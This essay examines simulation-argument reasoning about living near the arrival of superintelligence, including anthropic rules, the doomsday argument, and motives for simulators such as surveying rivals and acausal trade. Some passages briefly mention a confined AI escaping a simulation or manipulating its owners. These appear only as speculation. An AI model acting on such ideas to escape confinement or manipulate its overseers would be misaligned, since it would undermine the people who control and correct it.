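Suppose that 10 million original people have the relevant kind of curiosity, including all 10,000 AI workers, and that simulated people who do not work on AI are curious at the same rate as original ones. A curious original person then has a one in 1,000 chance of working on AI, which is far less surprising than one in 800,000. But curiosity is now also evidence of being simulated. Since a tenth of the simulated people at the transition work on AI, there are about 50.6 billion curious simulated people,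 and a curious person's odds of being simulated are about 5,000 to 1 before they consider their job. The job raises the odds by a further factor of about 1,000, to 5 million to 1 as before. Lermen's common cause changes how much of the evidence comes from the job and how much from the personality that led to it.

### How much influence AI workers have

Lermen also doubts that most AI workers have much influence. His example is an engineer who approves an AI tool's suggestion for raising a service's uptime from 99.2 to 99.3 percent. He thinks the companies are in a race that nobody controls, and compares them to someone who could have steered away from a waterfall fifteen minutes ago but has already gone over it. He suspects that removing Hitler or the Second World War from history would have changed how AI turned out more than anything people can do now.

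If simulators choose people for their influence, this objection removes most of the extra evidence that most AI workers are simulated. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 AI workers have any real influence, and those 100 make up a tenth of the simulated people at the transition. The odds that any one of the 100 is simulated rise to 500 million to 1. The other 9,900 have the same odds as the dentist, about 56 to 1.

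Simulators might still have reasons to include the engineer. Before running a history, they may not know which people will matter. They also can't work out what an influential person will decide without simulating the colleagues who bring that person results and argue with them. An AI worker's extra evidence therefore depends on how much their presence could change other people's decisions. It could be considerable for a researcher who advises the head of a laboratory, and close to nothing for someone whose work any of a thousand others would have done in the same way.

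The remark about Hitler also raises a doubt about the period, since simulators who cared about influence might prefer the 1930s. But simulators who changed something in the 1930s would have to run history forward to find out which AI resulted, so any simulation that got that far would include the transition. It would also include several earlier generations, so a smaller share of simulated people would live at the transition.

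### Whether the other people are conscious

An AI worker who thinks they live in a selective simulation should also think that most people around them have no experiences. One of Lermen's readers raised this objection to Alexander's reasoning, which seemed to imply that most people are philosophical zombies, beings that behave like conscious people but have no inner life. The reader asked why simulators would make anyone conscious if they could make zombies.

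Selective simulation doesn't require zombies in the usual philosophical sense, which are physically identical to conscious people. A person whom the AI worker never meets may need to be only a name in a news report. A commenter on *Our Reality* made a similar point about simulated trees, which have to look and feel right but need finer detail only when someone takes out a magnifying glass. People the AI worker knows well are harder to simplify. A husband or wife of twenty years has to respond sensibly to whatever the worker says, and a program that could do this would need to reproduce a good deal of a human mind. As the substitute becomes more convincing, there is less reason to think that it isn't conscious.

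Simulators would therefore be unlikely to choose the 90,000 other conscious people at random. They would more likely pick the AI workers' families and colleagues, and perhaps politicians who regulate AI. If they picked the same people in every simulation, those people would have the same odds of being simulated as the AI workers, 5 million to 1. A farmer with no connection to AI would then not be conscious in any simulation, so she could conclude from being conscious that she was original. One commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* applied similar reasoning to a parent whose young son has a talent for programming. If the theory is right, AIs will run more simulations of the parent if the son goes on to work on AI, so the parent should think it more likely that he will.

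The reader's second question, why anyone would be conscious, is harder to answer. *Our Reality* concedes that efficient simulations of the years before superintelligence might contain no conscious observers. A commenter pointed out that engineers simulate cars and aircraft without modelling their molecules, and that a much simpler model of society might be enough to predict roughly what kind of AI people would build. Another replied that simulators would still need to reproduce the brains of those most directly involved, in enough detail for them to decide as evolved creatures would. Working on AI adds evidence of being simulated only if both commenters are partly right, so that simulators need conscious people to predict what AI workers will do but can simulate nearly everyone else without consciousness.

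Some people accept the implication that others around them may not be conscious. In the comments on *Our Reality*, someone suggested that much of the world's apparent suffering may not be real. A co-author of the post replied that they were in mild chronic pain as they wrote. The commenter said they could not take this at face value if many apparent people might not be conscious, and the co-author agreed.

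An AI worker who is sure that strangers are conscious has to give up the extra evidence. In each selective simulation in the example, only 100,000 of the 8 billion apparent people are conscious, so a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being conscious. In the original history, that person is certainly conscious. If the AI worker is sure that one randomly chosen stranger is conscious, their odds of being in a selective simulation fall from 5,000,000:1 to 62.5:1. If they are sure about a second, the odds fall to about 1:1,300.

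A defender of the argument could reply that we believe strangers are conscious because we assume they have brains like ours, and a selective simulation would fake that similarity. But AI workers think their job is rare because they believe that only 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people do it. If they stop trusting what they know about strangers, they also have less reason to think their job is rare.

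## How the answer depends on the rule for reasoning about one's own existence

The 98% in the earlier example rests on the assumption that the simulations exist. But there may never be any, or humanity may die out before anyone can run them. SSA and SIA differ sharply on whether living at the transition is evidence for or against these possibilities.

### Three possible worlds

Suppose there are only three possibilities:

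- World A has a long future and no simulations. It contains 10¹⁶ people, and 8 billion of them live at the transition.
- World B has the same future plus the simulations from the earlier example, so 508 billion people live at the transition.
- World C ends in extinction soon after the transition, when 10¹¹ people have lived. Here too, 8 billion live at the transition.

Suppose also that someone who has not yet considered when they live gives A a probability of 89%, B 1% and C 10%.

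Under SIA, they should multiply each prior by the number of people in their situation. In billions, that is 0.89 × 8 = 7.12 for A, 0.01 × 508 = 5.08 for B and 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 for C. The three numbers add up to 13, so the probabilities become 55%, 39% and 6%.

Under SSA, they should multiply each prior by the share of the reference class that is in their situation. If the class contains everyone who ever lives, that share is 0.8 per million in A, about 51 per million in B and 80,000 per million in C. Multiplying by the priors gives roughly 0.7, 0.5 and 8,000 per million, so C gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

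If the class contains only people at the transition, the share is 100% in all three worlds, and the priors stay as they were.

| | Prior | SIA | SSA, everyone in the class | SSA, only people at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long future, no simulations | 89% | 55% | 0.009% | 89% |
| B: long future with simulations | 1% | 39% | 0.006% | 1% |
| C: early extinction | 10% | 6% | 99.98% | 10% |
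| Chance that someone at the transition is simulated | | 38% | 0.006% | 1% |

The last row is the probability of B times 98%, since someone can be simulated only if B is actual. With the same priors and observation, the chance of being simulated is more than one in three under one rule and less than one in 10,000 under another.

### Early extinction as a rival explanation

SIA and the wide version of SSA agree about A and B. Under both, B starts out 89 times less likely than A and ends up only 1.4 times less likely, because the two worlds have almost the same total population and B has 63.5 times as many people at the transition. If C were impossible, the two rules would give the same answer, and our position would be evidence for simulations under both, as Tallinn claims.

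They disagree about C. Both simulations and extinction make our position less unusual, simulations by adding people who share it and extinction by removing people who don't. Extinction has a much larger effect in this example, since about 8% of everyone in C lives at the transition, compared with 0.005% in B.

According to the doomsday argument, our early position among all humans is evidence that humanity will end early. In Carlsmith's version, humanity either dies out after 200 billion lives or survives until there have been 200 trillion. Someone initially gives early extinction a 10% probability. If humanity survives, only one human in a thousand is among the first 200 billion, so finding oneself there favours early extinction by a factor of a thousand. Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, the probability of early extinction rises from 10% to 99%.

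Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the philosopher John Leslie's answer to the natural objection that people who have not been born yet can't be part of any draw. In Leslie's example, someone gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people several centuries later. You have an emerald and don't know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, so that is the sensible bet, even though the 5,000 are not yet alive in the earlier century. This answers the objection but doesn't establish the doomsday argument, which is an inference from which person you are to how many people there will be. Leslie fixes the number of recipients in advance and asks only which of them you are, so a supporter of SIA can accept the bet and still reject the doomsday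 inference.

Pereira applies similar reasoning to AI. He weights minds by how much conscious experience they have, just as water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land because it covers more area, even though there are more countries than oceans. If conscious superintelligences came to dominate the future, nearly all experience would be theirs and ours would be very atypical. He concludes that we probably won't create them. This is awkward for anyone who uses SSA to argue for transition simulations, because that argument assumes the simulators are superintelligences.

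Pereira doubts that simulations could rescue the argument by keeping human-like minds common. A computer can't simulate a universe as complex as its own in real time, and he thinks a simulation that saved on detail would probably give its inhabitants a poorer world than ours. His second reason is weak, because a simulation could leave out details such as the inside of the Earth without its inhabitants noticing. But the number of simulated people required is a problem. If half of all simulated people live at the transition, as in the example, simulators would have to create about 2 × 10¹⁵ people in total, rather than 10¹², before 8% of everyone in B lived there, as in C. Even then, B's probability would be only 9%, because its prior is a tenth of C's. As the number of simulations grew without limit, the share of people in B who live at the transition would approach one half, and B's probability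 would approach 38%.

C also has to be an extinction that leaves no conscious minds behind. If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with its own conscious minds, our position would be as unusual as it is in A, provided those minds belong in the reference class.

### What SIA responds to

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, defines SIA as reasoning as if one were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, given what one knows. As a formula:

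P_SIA(N = n and X = x) = n × P(N = n and X = x) ÷ E(N)

N is the number of observers whose situation is indistinguishable from yours, and X is anything else you are uncertain about. P is the probability before you take your own existence into account. Dividing by E(N), the expected value of N, makes the new probabilities add up to one. In the three-world example, E(N) is 13 billion, so the new probability of B is 508 × 0.01 ÷ 13, or 39%.

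The formula doesn't include the total population. A trillion simulated Romans would add nothing to B's probability, because you know you aren't one of them. The formula doesn't include the length of the future either, so the doomsday argument fails under SIA. C's probability drops from 10% to 6% only because B's rises, and A remains 8.9 times as likely as C.

Once you know N, the correction disappears altogether:

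P_SIA(X = x, given N = n) = P(X = x, given N = n)

If someone at the transition learned that exactly 8 billion people would ever be in their position, they could rule out B. The factor n is the same for A and C, so it would cancel, leaving them with probabilities of about 90% and 10%, the same as without SIA.

Armstrong illustrated this elsewhere with a population at three times, past, present and future. The past population is 3. At each of the next two steps it rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability, which makes nine equally likely histories. We live in the present, so SIA weights each history by its present population. The three histories with a present population of 4 get a probability of 4/27 each, those with 3 get 3/27 each, and those with 2 get 2/27 each.

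If you learn that the past and future populations are both 3, the present population could be 4, 3 or 2. Under SIA, the chance that it is 4 is 4/9 instead of 1/3. But if you learn only that the present population is 4, future populations of 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely with or without SIA. SIA makes no difference in this case because your existence is evidence only about the present population, which you already know.

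We can count the original people alive today, assuming we are among them, but we can't count simulated people in our position. SIA therefore has no effect on the choice between A and C, but a large effect on B. It also changes what Tallinn's lottery is about, because the shortness of our period compared with the future no longer matters. Someone who uses SIA needn't be surprised to live early, but must take seriously any hypothesis on which a great many people are in their situation.

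### What speaks for and against each rule

Philosophers usually test these rules on the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? SSA, with her possible awakenings as the reference class, gives a half, and SIA gives a third. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (Barlow, 2024) cites a review suggesting that most philosophers favour a third, although the literature doesn't reflect this because people who think a question is settled write fewer papers about it.

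The philosopher Adam Elga argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of a third. The experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until Monday afternoon to toss it. If they tell her at midday that it is Monday, they have not yet tossed the coin, and she should give heads a half. So "Monday and heads" is as likely as "Monday and tails". If the coin lands tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely, so all three possibilities are equally likely, and only one of them is heads. Someone who starts with a half and updates in the normal way has to be two-thirds confident, after learning that it is Monday, that a fair coin tossed that afternoon will land heads.

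The same flaw is much worse with larger populations. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide between the long future of A and the extinction of C. Under SSA with everyone in the reference class, the odds are 100,000 to 1 in favour of extinction. In a more extreme example from Carlsmith, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy, and you resolve to create a trillion people if it doesn't swerve. Under SSA you should now expect it to swerve, because you would be a very untypical person if it didn't. SIA has trouble with similar cases, but Carlsmith thinks SSA's result is worse.

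Another of his objections concerns people you know you are not. In one case, ten people are in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. After an hour, a coin toss decides whether God kills the nine or the one. Under both SIA and SSA, a survivor should be 10% confident of wearing red. In a second case, the coin toss decides which of the two groups God creates. SIA still gives 10%, but SSA gives 50%. It is hard to see why the answer should depend on whether the missing people died or never lived.

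SSA also requires a choice of reference class. The narrow class of people at the transition avoids the trouble with coins, but it prevents us from learning anything from our position. For example, two histories might be equally likely and the same size. In one, 8 billion people see superintelligence approaching, and in the other a recurring illusion makes half of all people think they see it. Having that experience ought to favour the second history, but with the narrow class it favours neither. A class of intermediate size could leave out digital minds, which would block the doomsday argument if most future people are digital. It would also leave out simulated people, unless it made an exception for digital minds that believe they are biological. Carlsmith considers it ad hoc to pick a class to avoid a conclusion.

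The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. In this thought experiment, two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. Physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who uses SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

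SIA is equally presumptuous about World B. If World B's simulations held a thousand times as many people and its prior stayed at 1%, SIA would raise its probability to 99.8% without any new evidence of simulators. A supporter of SIA can reply that worlds with more people should have lower priors, but the priors would have to shrink as fast as the populations grow. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of a civilisation that does nothing except simulate your current experience over and over. Taken to its limit, SIA makes one certain that the universe contains infinitely many people in one's situation, and the formula then fails because E(N) is infinite.

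Carlsmith accepts these costs, partly because SSA leads to equally presumptuous conclusions in other cases, such as the doomsday argument. I think this comparison favours SIA over SSA, but it doesn't make the 39% reliable.

 39% follows from a 1% prior on one particular number of simulations, and there is little evidence on which to base such a prior.

### Treating it as a question about decisions

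Armstrong thinks the dispute between the rules persists because probability is the wrong tool. If experimenters repeated the Sleeping Beauty experiment many times, heads would be the right answer in half of the experiments but only a third of the awakenings, and probability theory doesn't determine which to count. Under his anthropic decision theory, Beauty should choose what to do based on what she values and the fact that her copies will decide as she does.

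Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, tails counts double because she buys two coupons. At a price of £x, her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive below about 67p. If she regards the Monday and Tuesday Beauties as two people and cares about their average winnings, her expected gain is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay no more than 50p. Both calculations give tails a probability of ½, but the first leads her to bet as a believer in SIA would, and the second as a believer in SSA would.

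The approach also applies to the three worlds. Suppose someone offers everyone at the transition, simulated or original, a ticket that pays £1 if B is actual, and that they all make the same decision. People who care about total winnings should pay up to 39p. Those who care about the average among people at the transition should pay up to 1p, and those who care about the average over everyone who ever lives, up to 0.006p. These prices match B's three probabilities in the table. Armstrong himself notes that the reference class in SSA plays the same role as the group whose welfare one averages.

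He treats the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose two independent events are equally likely, and one would secure humanity's long future while the other has no bearing on it. Someone who cares about average welfare would rather receive £1 if the irrelevant event happens, because that pound may be averaged over a small population. If each event has a 50% chance and the populations are those of A and C, a £1 bet on the irrelevant event is worth about 50,000 times as much to them as the same bet on the other. This preference makes them appear to expect doom, but it comes only from averaging welfare over the population.

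Vladimir Nesov reached a related view in the comments on *Our Reality*. He argued that a person should weigh whole worlds as possibilities, not locations within them. Several instances of one mind in the same world shape that world together, so counting the world once for each instance is double-counting. If the simulations in B were exact copies of the original population, each person would have 63.5 instances on average. SIA would weight B by that number, whereas Nesov would leave its probability at 1%. He doubts that the probability of being one particular instance means anything.

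This is compatible with paying 39p for the ticket. The copies don't make B more likely, but they multiply the stakes if B is actual. The objection is weaker if the simulated people only resemble us, since they are then different people rather than more instances of us. Another commenter replied to Nesov that simulators might switch a simulation off, so anyone who cares whether their own instance survives has a reason to ask where it is.

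Carlsmith objects to treating questions about belief as questions about betting. Someone who wonders whether the universe contains many copies of them seems to be asking what is true, and bets can be a poor guide to that. For example, a person who thinks there is an even chance that their sandwich is poisoned may refuse an even bet that it is, because if they won, they might not live to spend the money.

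Attempts to settle the matter by betting have had mixed results. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that if people consider only what their own choices cause, and payoffs add up, someone who answers a third in Sleeping Beauty always maximises her expected payout, while someone who answers a half sometimes fails to. But Armstrong notes that someone who answers a half and treats her own choice as evidence of what her copies will choose generally acts the same way as someone who answers a third and considers only what her own choice causes, so their behaviour doesn't show which probability is right.

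### Being unsure which rule is right

The simplest approach is to average the answers, weighted by one's confidence in each rule. Someone who splits their confidence equally among the table's three columns should give A 48%, B 13% and C 39%, and put their chance of being simulated at about 13%. Carlsmith does a similar calculation for the presumptuous philosopher, though he warns that the right way to handle uncertainty about the rules may be more complicated.

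Nearly all of the 13% chance that we are simulated comes from SIA, and most of the 39% chance of early extinction comes from the wide version of SSA. Averaging across the rules also limits the effect of the number of simulated people. If the simulations held a thousand times as many people, the chance that we are simulated would rise from 13% to about 35%, even though it would be above 99% under SIA alone.

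Ordinary evidence about simulators matters under every rule. If such evidence justified raising B's prior from 1% to 10% and lowering A's by the same amount, the chance of being simulated would rise from 38% to 86% under SIA, from 1% to 10% under the narrow version of SSA, and from 0.006% to 0.06% under the wide version.

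## Why a superintelligence might simulate the origins of others

Nobody has observed a simulator, so evidence about simulators must come from reasoning about what a superintelligence would want to know. Writers have proposed several things it might learn by simulating the years before a superintelligence appears. Each proposal supports the claim that approaching transformative AI is evidence that we are simulated only if the superintelligence couldn't learn the same thing with fewer resources, for example from theory or from models that contain no conscious people.

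### Conversation across great distances

Tallinn suggested that superintelligences want to find one another and talk. Even at the speed of light, a superintelligence in our galaxy that thought a million times faster than a human would wait about five trillion years of its own time for a reply from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. Signals to the most distant regions would never arrive, and travelling there would waste a great deal of energy.

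Tallinn's alternative assumes that a computer could in principle reproduce any physical process. On this assumption, a distant superintelligence is the result of a long natural computation, and talking to it means examining and interacting with that result. Another superintelligence could run the same computation locally and talk to the copy instead. If the distant one also simulated and talked to an accurate copy of its partner, neither could distinguish the exchange from real contact.

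A superintelligence would first have to decide which others to simulate. Tallinn proposed that it search "mind space" by simulating many physically possible superintelligences and keeping the ones that seem most interesting and useful to talk to. If several of them shared a past, it would simulate that past only once to save computing power. This would also affect how many simulated people live in each period.

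A superintelligence that only wanted good conversation could design a partner from scratch. It would need to simulate origins only if it wanted a partner that exists outside its computer, because a mind that could arise from a natural history is more likely to exist than an arbitrary program. Tallinn assumes a universe so large that a great many possible histories happen somewhere. But then each superintelligence has an enormous number of possible partners, and a conversation is mutual only if the partner it picks also picks it.

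### Sizing up rivals

In *Our Reality*, a superintelligence called a "paperclip maximiser" simulates us to learn about rivals it may meet. The name comes from a stock example of an AI that would turn everything it can reach into something its makers would consider worthless, though the simulator's real goal is almost certainly not paperclips.

The argument assumes that humans will probably create a superintelligence. If humans are a fairly typical intelligent species, other species often create one too. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it knows its competitors, so these AIs would spend significant resources on learning about them. Finally, the argument assumes that we are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most people like us.

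Knowing how often each kind of rival arises would help the AI decide how much of its resources to put into weapons. If two superintelligences could infer each other's values before they met, they could avoid a destructive war or start trading early. The post recommends starting with biological species because evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than engineers can. It also recommends stopping before the new superintelligence is running, because it might find a way to do damage outside the simulation, and others like it might treat the simulation as a hostile act.

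Even a modest survey would involve many simulations. Suppose the simulator wants to know what share p of civilisations build an AI with a certain goal. After n independent simulations, the standard error of its estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is about a half, 10,000 simulations give a standard error of half a percentage point. To find one example of a dangerous type of AI that arises in one history in a million, the simulator would need to run about a million simulations. If one civilisation in ten produced a superintelligence that ran 10,000 simulations, there would be 1,000 simulated civilisations for every original one.

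The survey would tell the simulator more about its rivals' goals than about their strength. A rival's strength depends largely on when it started to expand and how much matter it has reached, and the simulator could estimate both from astronomy and biology without reproducing anyone's politics or research laboratories. A commenter on *Our Reality* objected that a superintelligence would keep developing long after the simulation had to stop, so studying its makers to predict it would be like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. The commenter thought the simulator would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory. This objection is good if the rival's goals change as it develops, but weaker if the rival takes care to preserve them.

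The survey would also be pointless for this purpose if superintelligences never met. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Alien Civilizations, UFOs, and the Future of Humanity*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that each expanding civilisation will hear about and even meet thousands of others before the expansion of the universe separates them, in roughly 150 billion years. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* uses a model to estimate that alien civilisations would on average occupy between 30% and 95% of space if we were absent. Both claims depend on uncertain assumptions about how often civilisations arise, but they suggest that a superintelligence should take the possibility of neighbours seriously.

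### A bargain between strangers

Acausal trade gives a superintelligence a reason to care about others even if it will never meet them. Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* shows how two superintelligences might reach a deal without exchanging a message, although these two expect to meet eventually.

A superintelligence named 9-tsiak comes into existence more than two billion years ago with the goal of maximising a quantity called A. Because the universe is already old, 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. A rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably destroy 9-tsiak and everything it values.

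But given a few thousand years, 9-tsiak could build weapons that would ruin large regions of space for its rival, so the rival should be willing to make concessions in return for a surrender. Rather than wait for the war, 9-tsiak models the oldest superintelligence in a sealed-off part of its own mind and negotiates with the model.

The model points out that the oldest superintelligence was once in the same position, since it too woke up believing that it was probably not the first. It asks 9-tsiak to imagine two civilisations a thousand light-years apart, both about to build a superintelligence. When one of them succeeds, its superintelligence can't tell whether the other civilisation has also built one in the last thousand years. Both superintelligences therefore gain by adopting a policy before they know which is stronger. Under this policy, the stronger one protects the other's values,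 as long as this isn't too inconvenient and the other has adopted the same policy. 9-tsiak accepts, and expects the real older superintelligence to have reasoned its way to the same terms.

The model then asks 9-tsiak to spare any biological civilisation that might one day build a superintelligence. 9-tsiak objects that beings who don't exist have no leverage. The model answers that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared its makers, and 9-tsiak gives in. A commenter found this demand absurd, because a superintelligence considering the offer already exists, so refusing can't prevent its own creation. It might do better to make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer civilisations that have not built one yet. Punishing it could also be dangerous, since its conquests might have made it stronger than its punisher.

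Another commenter noticed that the first part of the deal appeals mainly to superintelligences that get less out of each additional star. One that values every paperclip equally would rather have a 50.001% chance of the whole universe than be sure of half. Even so, it might accept a deal to avoid the destruction of a war. If a war destroyed a tenth of the universe, an even chance of winning the rest would be worth 45% of the universe, less than the guaranteed half.

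In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander describes how two superintelligences can gain further from what he calls a values handshake, in which both replace their goals with a mixture of the two. If an AI that wants paperclips has a 60% chance of defeating one that wants thumbtacks, both can adopt a goal of 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. They can then use each resource for whichever product it suits better, and face any third party together.

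### Estimating what the partner wants

9-tsiak never finds out what its older rival wants. It can still agree to stay out of the rival's territory, but it can't protect the rival's values without knowing what they are. It could ask if the two were going to meet, but superintelligences that will never meet have to infer each other's values before they can protect them.

In the earlier example of forests and whales, suppose the superintelligence with dry land gives up one unit of whatever it values to plant forests, and its partner's whales are worth five units to it. If half of all superintelligences with oceans want forests, and 80% of those would return the favour, planting brings in 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2 units on average and is worthwhile. If only a tenth want forests, the average falls to 0.4 units and planting is not worthwhile.

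The superintelligence can't observe those shares, but it could estimate them by simulating a large sample of civilisations until each is about to build a superintelligence, and recording how often the new AI would have each set of goals. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) gives trade with AIs that are out of contact as one reason to run such simulations.

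The survey is most useful if goals vary between civilisations but still follow a pattern. A handful of simulations would be enough if nearly every civilisation built an AI that wanted the same thing. If no two AIs wanted anything similar, the survey would find no common demand for forests or whales.

Simulators would also want to know which superintelligences return favours. In the closing note of *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander speculates that a superintelligence might simulate combinations of values to decide who would make a good partner. His being kind to a beggar might then persuade distant superintelligences in a position like the beggar's to be friendlier to values like his. He adds that he hasn't thought this part through. A simulation that stops before the AI is running would provide better evidence about the AI's goals than about how it bargains.

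### Cooperation without simulating the partner

In *Acausal normalcy*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that simulation is an inefficient way to reach such agreements. If two civilisations simulate each other, the simulations nest without end. The civilisations can instead reason about each other using arguments that refer to themselves but still finish. Critch's simplest example is Payor's lemma, a result in logic.

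Let x be the statement that both sides cooperate, and let □x mean that x has a proof. Suppose each side follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove that "if x has a proof, then x is true". A proof that both will cooperate then takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This holds for any statement x.
2. □x → □(□x → x). By line 1, a proof of x gives a proof of (□x → x).
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the rule that both sides follow.
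4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). The lines so far are a proof of (□x → x).
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

Each side can write out this proof without simulating the other, provided it knows which rule the other follows.

Critch also thinks that superintelligences would do better to work out what the whole population of distant civilisations values than to look for partners one at a time, because many civilisations might reward the same behaviour. He expects much of what they agree on to be general norms, such as not crossing a boundary without the consent of whoever is on the other side. Anyone who reflects on cell membranes, fences or national borders can come up with such a norm, and can guess that others will too.

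The proof doesn't establish what cooperating would involve. Two superintelligences could prove that both will cooperate and still not know whether to plant forests or keep whales. The endless nesting is also a problem only if the simulation includes a finished superintelligence, as Tallinn's conversations require. A survey of origins can stop before anyone in it can run simulations. Critch's argument therefore weakens Tallinn's motive more than the motive for a survey, though the survey would be less valuable if general norms covered most of what superintelligences want from one another.

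Some of Critch's readers thought that simulations would still have a role. One expected a superintelligence to use both proofs and simulations, because each method of learning about others would have diminishing returns. Another asked how his proposal differs from evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents help others who reason like them because their choices are correlated. This cooperation doesn't require simulations either, but an agent still has to estimate what the others want before it can help them.

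*Our Reality* mentions that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to one another. This seems plausible for how they bargain, since they would all understand bargaining very well. But their goals may be much harder to predict from theory, because they could depend on details of how a particular species trained its AI.

### Studying its own history

A superintelligence might also want to know why its own history went as it did. Its records would not show what would have happened under different conditions. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene compares simulations of human history and its possible variations to scientific experiments.

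*Why I think we live in a "simulation"* lists questions that simulators might research, including when a civilisation pauses AI development, never builds superintelligence, or builds a superintelligence that destroys it. Simulators might also add someone like Elon Musk to the world of 2000 to find out how much one person can change a century.

A commenter on that post suggested dividing the work into parts that need less computation. One study could examine how training data and methods affect an AI's behaviour, and another could examine how researchers make decisions under pressure from competitors and governments. The government officials in the second study could talk to simple programs instead of conscious people. Simulators would need to run the whole civilisation only if they wanted to learn how the parts affect one another.

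One of Lermen's readers came to find this kind of curiosity plausible by thinking about the origin of life, which fascinates humans even though the first organisms were much simpler than we are. But biologists study the origin of life through separate chemistry experiments, and would not need to recreate the whole early Earth even if they could.

If our descendants or their AIs are the simulators, this motive leads more directly than the others to simulations of humans in particular. But the simulators would learn less about rivals and trading partners, because even many variations on human history would only show what humans might have built, not what a species with different instincts would build.

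### Learning from other civilisations' philosophy

In the discussion of *Our Reality*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed a forerunner of Bitcoin, proposed that our simulators are a civilisation trying to solve philosophy and want to see how others approach it. This could give them new ideas or expose blind spots in their thinking. They could also learn whether advanced civilisations all arrive at the same values and the same theory of rational choice.

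Another participant asked why the simulators would let so many civilisations do philosophy badly instead of sharing what they know. One answer was that they might fear that their own approach is wrong but too attractive for anyone who discovers it to give up. Analytic and continental philosophers, for example, have trouble appreciating each other's work. Simulators with this fear would want other traditions to develop independently, and would debate with them only at the end. Another suggestion was that the simulators do help in most simulations, but the civilisations they help quickly reach dead ends, so we find ourselves in one that gets no help.

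Simulators who want help with philosophy have a reason to simulate a whole world, even though a single gifted philosopher might take less computation. Someone who woke up alone in an obviously artificial place would know that they were working for somebody else, and might try to deceive the simulators. People in what looks like their own world want to solve philosophical problems for their own sake, and they have colleagues and institutions to correct them. A more serious difficulty than the extra computation is that the simulators need some standard for recognising good philosophy. If they have a reliable one, they could use it to build a better philosopher directly.

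A commenter found Dai's motive more plausible than the search for rivals, because humans are probably not clever enough to invent a kind of superintelligence the simulators haven't thought of. This is a weak objection, since a simulator that had thought of every kind would still not know how common each one is. Dai's motive gives simulators less reason to concentrate on our period. A civilisation might do most of its best philosophy after it builds superintelligence, and simulators who wanted to read the results would have to keep the simulation running past that point.

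### Ranking the kinds of simulation

Turchin and colleagues tried to work out which kind of simulation we would most likely be in. They assumed that the chance of being in a given kind is proportional to how often anyone runs it, and guessed how many simulations various purposes would require.

| Purpose | Guess at the number of simulations |
|---|---|
| Resurrecting people who have died | Possibly one |
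| Working out human values by simulating humans | A few |
| Generating data to train a new AI | Probably not very many |
| Confining a new AI in a virtual world | Ten to thousands |
| Helping a confined AI to manipulate its owners | Ten to thousands |
| Explaining why no aliens are visible | Many |
| Exploring how superintelligence arises | Perhaps trillions |

They also argued that simulations needing little computation should outnumber those needing a lot. Simulating every atom in the observable universe might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, while simulating a single human mind might take between 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰. They tentatively concluded that we are most likely to be in a simulation that uses little computation and depicts a possible history close to the arrival of superintelligence, centred on one observer and made for science or entertainment. Their other main candidate is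 a simulation that a superintelligence designs to contain as large a share of all observers as possible, perhaps to resurrect the dead.

The simulators could be aliens rather than our descendants. Turchin and colleagues point out that aliens who see no other civilisations would want to know why, and could simulate many possible ones to estimate how common civilisations are and what usually destroys them. Such a simulation would look much the same to the people inside it as one that our own future AI ran to study its origins.

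The ranking has two weaknesses. The figure of trillions comes from a plan to make every possible hostile AI suspect that it is in a simulation, so that it hesitates to harm humans. A survey of AI goals would need far fewer simulations. The number of simulations is also a poor guide to where most people are, because a trillion simulations with one conscious person each contain as many people as 125 simulations with 8 billion people each.

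### Better uses for the computers

Lermen suspects a superintelligence would have no strong incentive to simulate us. It could instead use its computers to create endless bliss, or to plan for war or cooperation with other superintelligences. He compares simulating us to arranging thousands of stones in prime-numbered piles, which he would never do even if he had enormous resources. The best motive he had heard came from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who suggested that superintelligences might run such simulations to predict one another's preferences, but still thought it unlikely.

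The comparison with stones works well against idle curiosity about the past, but less well against the search for rivals and trading partners. Those simulations are meant to help plan for war or cooperation, which Lermen himself lists among the better uses.

A commenter on *are we so good to simulate* objected more generally that even if simulating us would take a tiny amount of resources, so would astronomically many other things, and a superintelligence with finite resources will do only a few of them. The reply was that a few simulations would be enough to make us very uncertain whether we are simulated, since as far as we know there is only one original of us.

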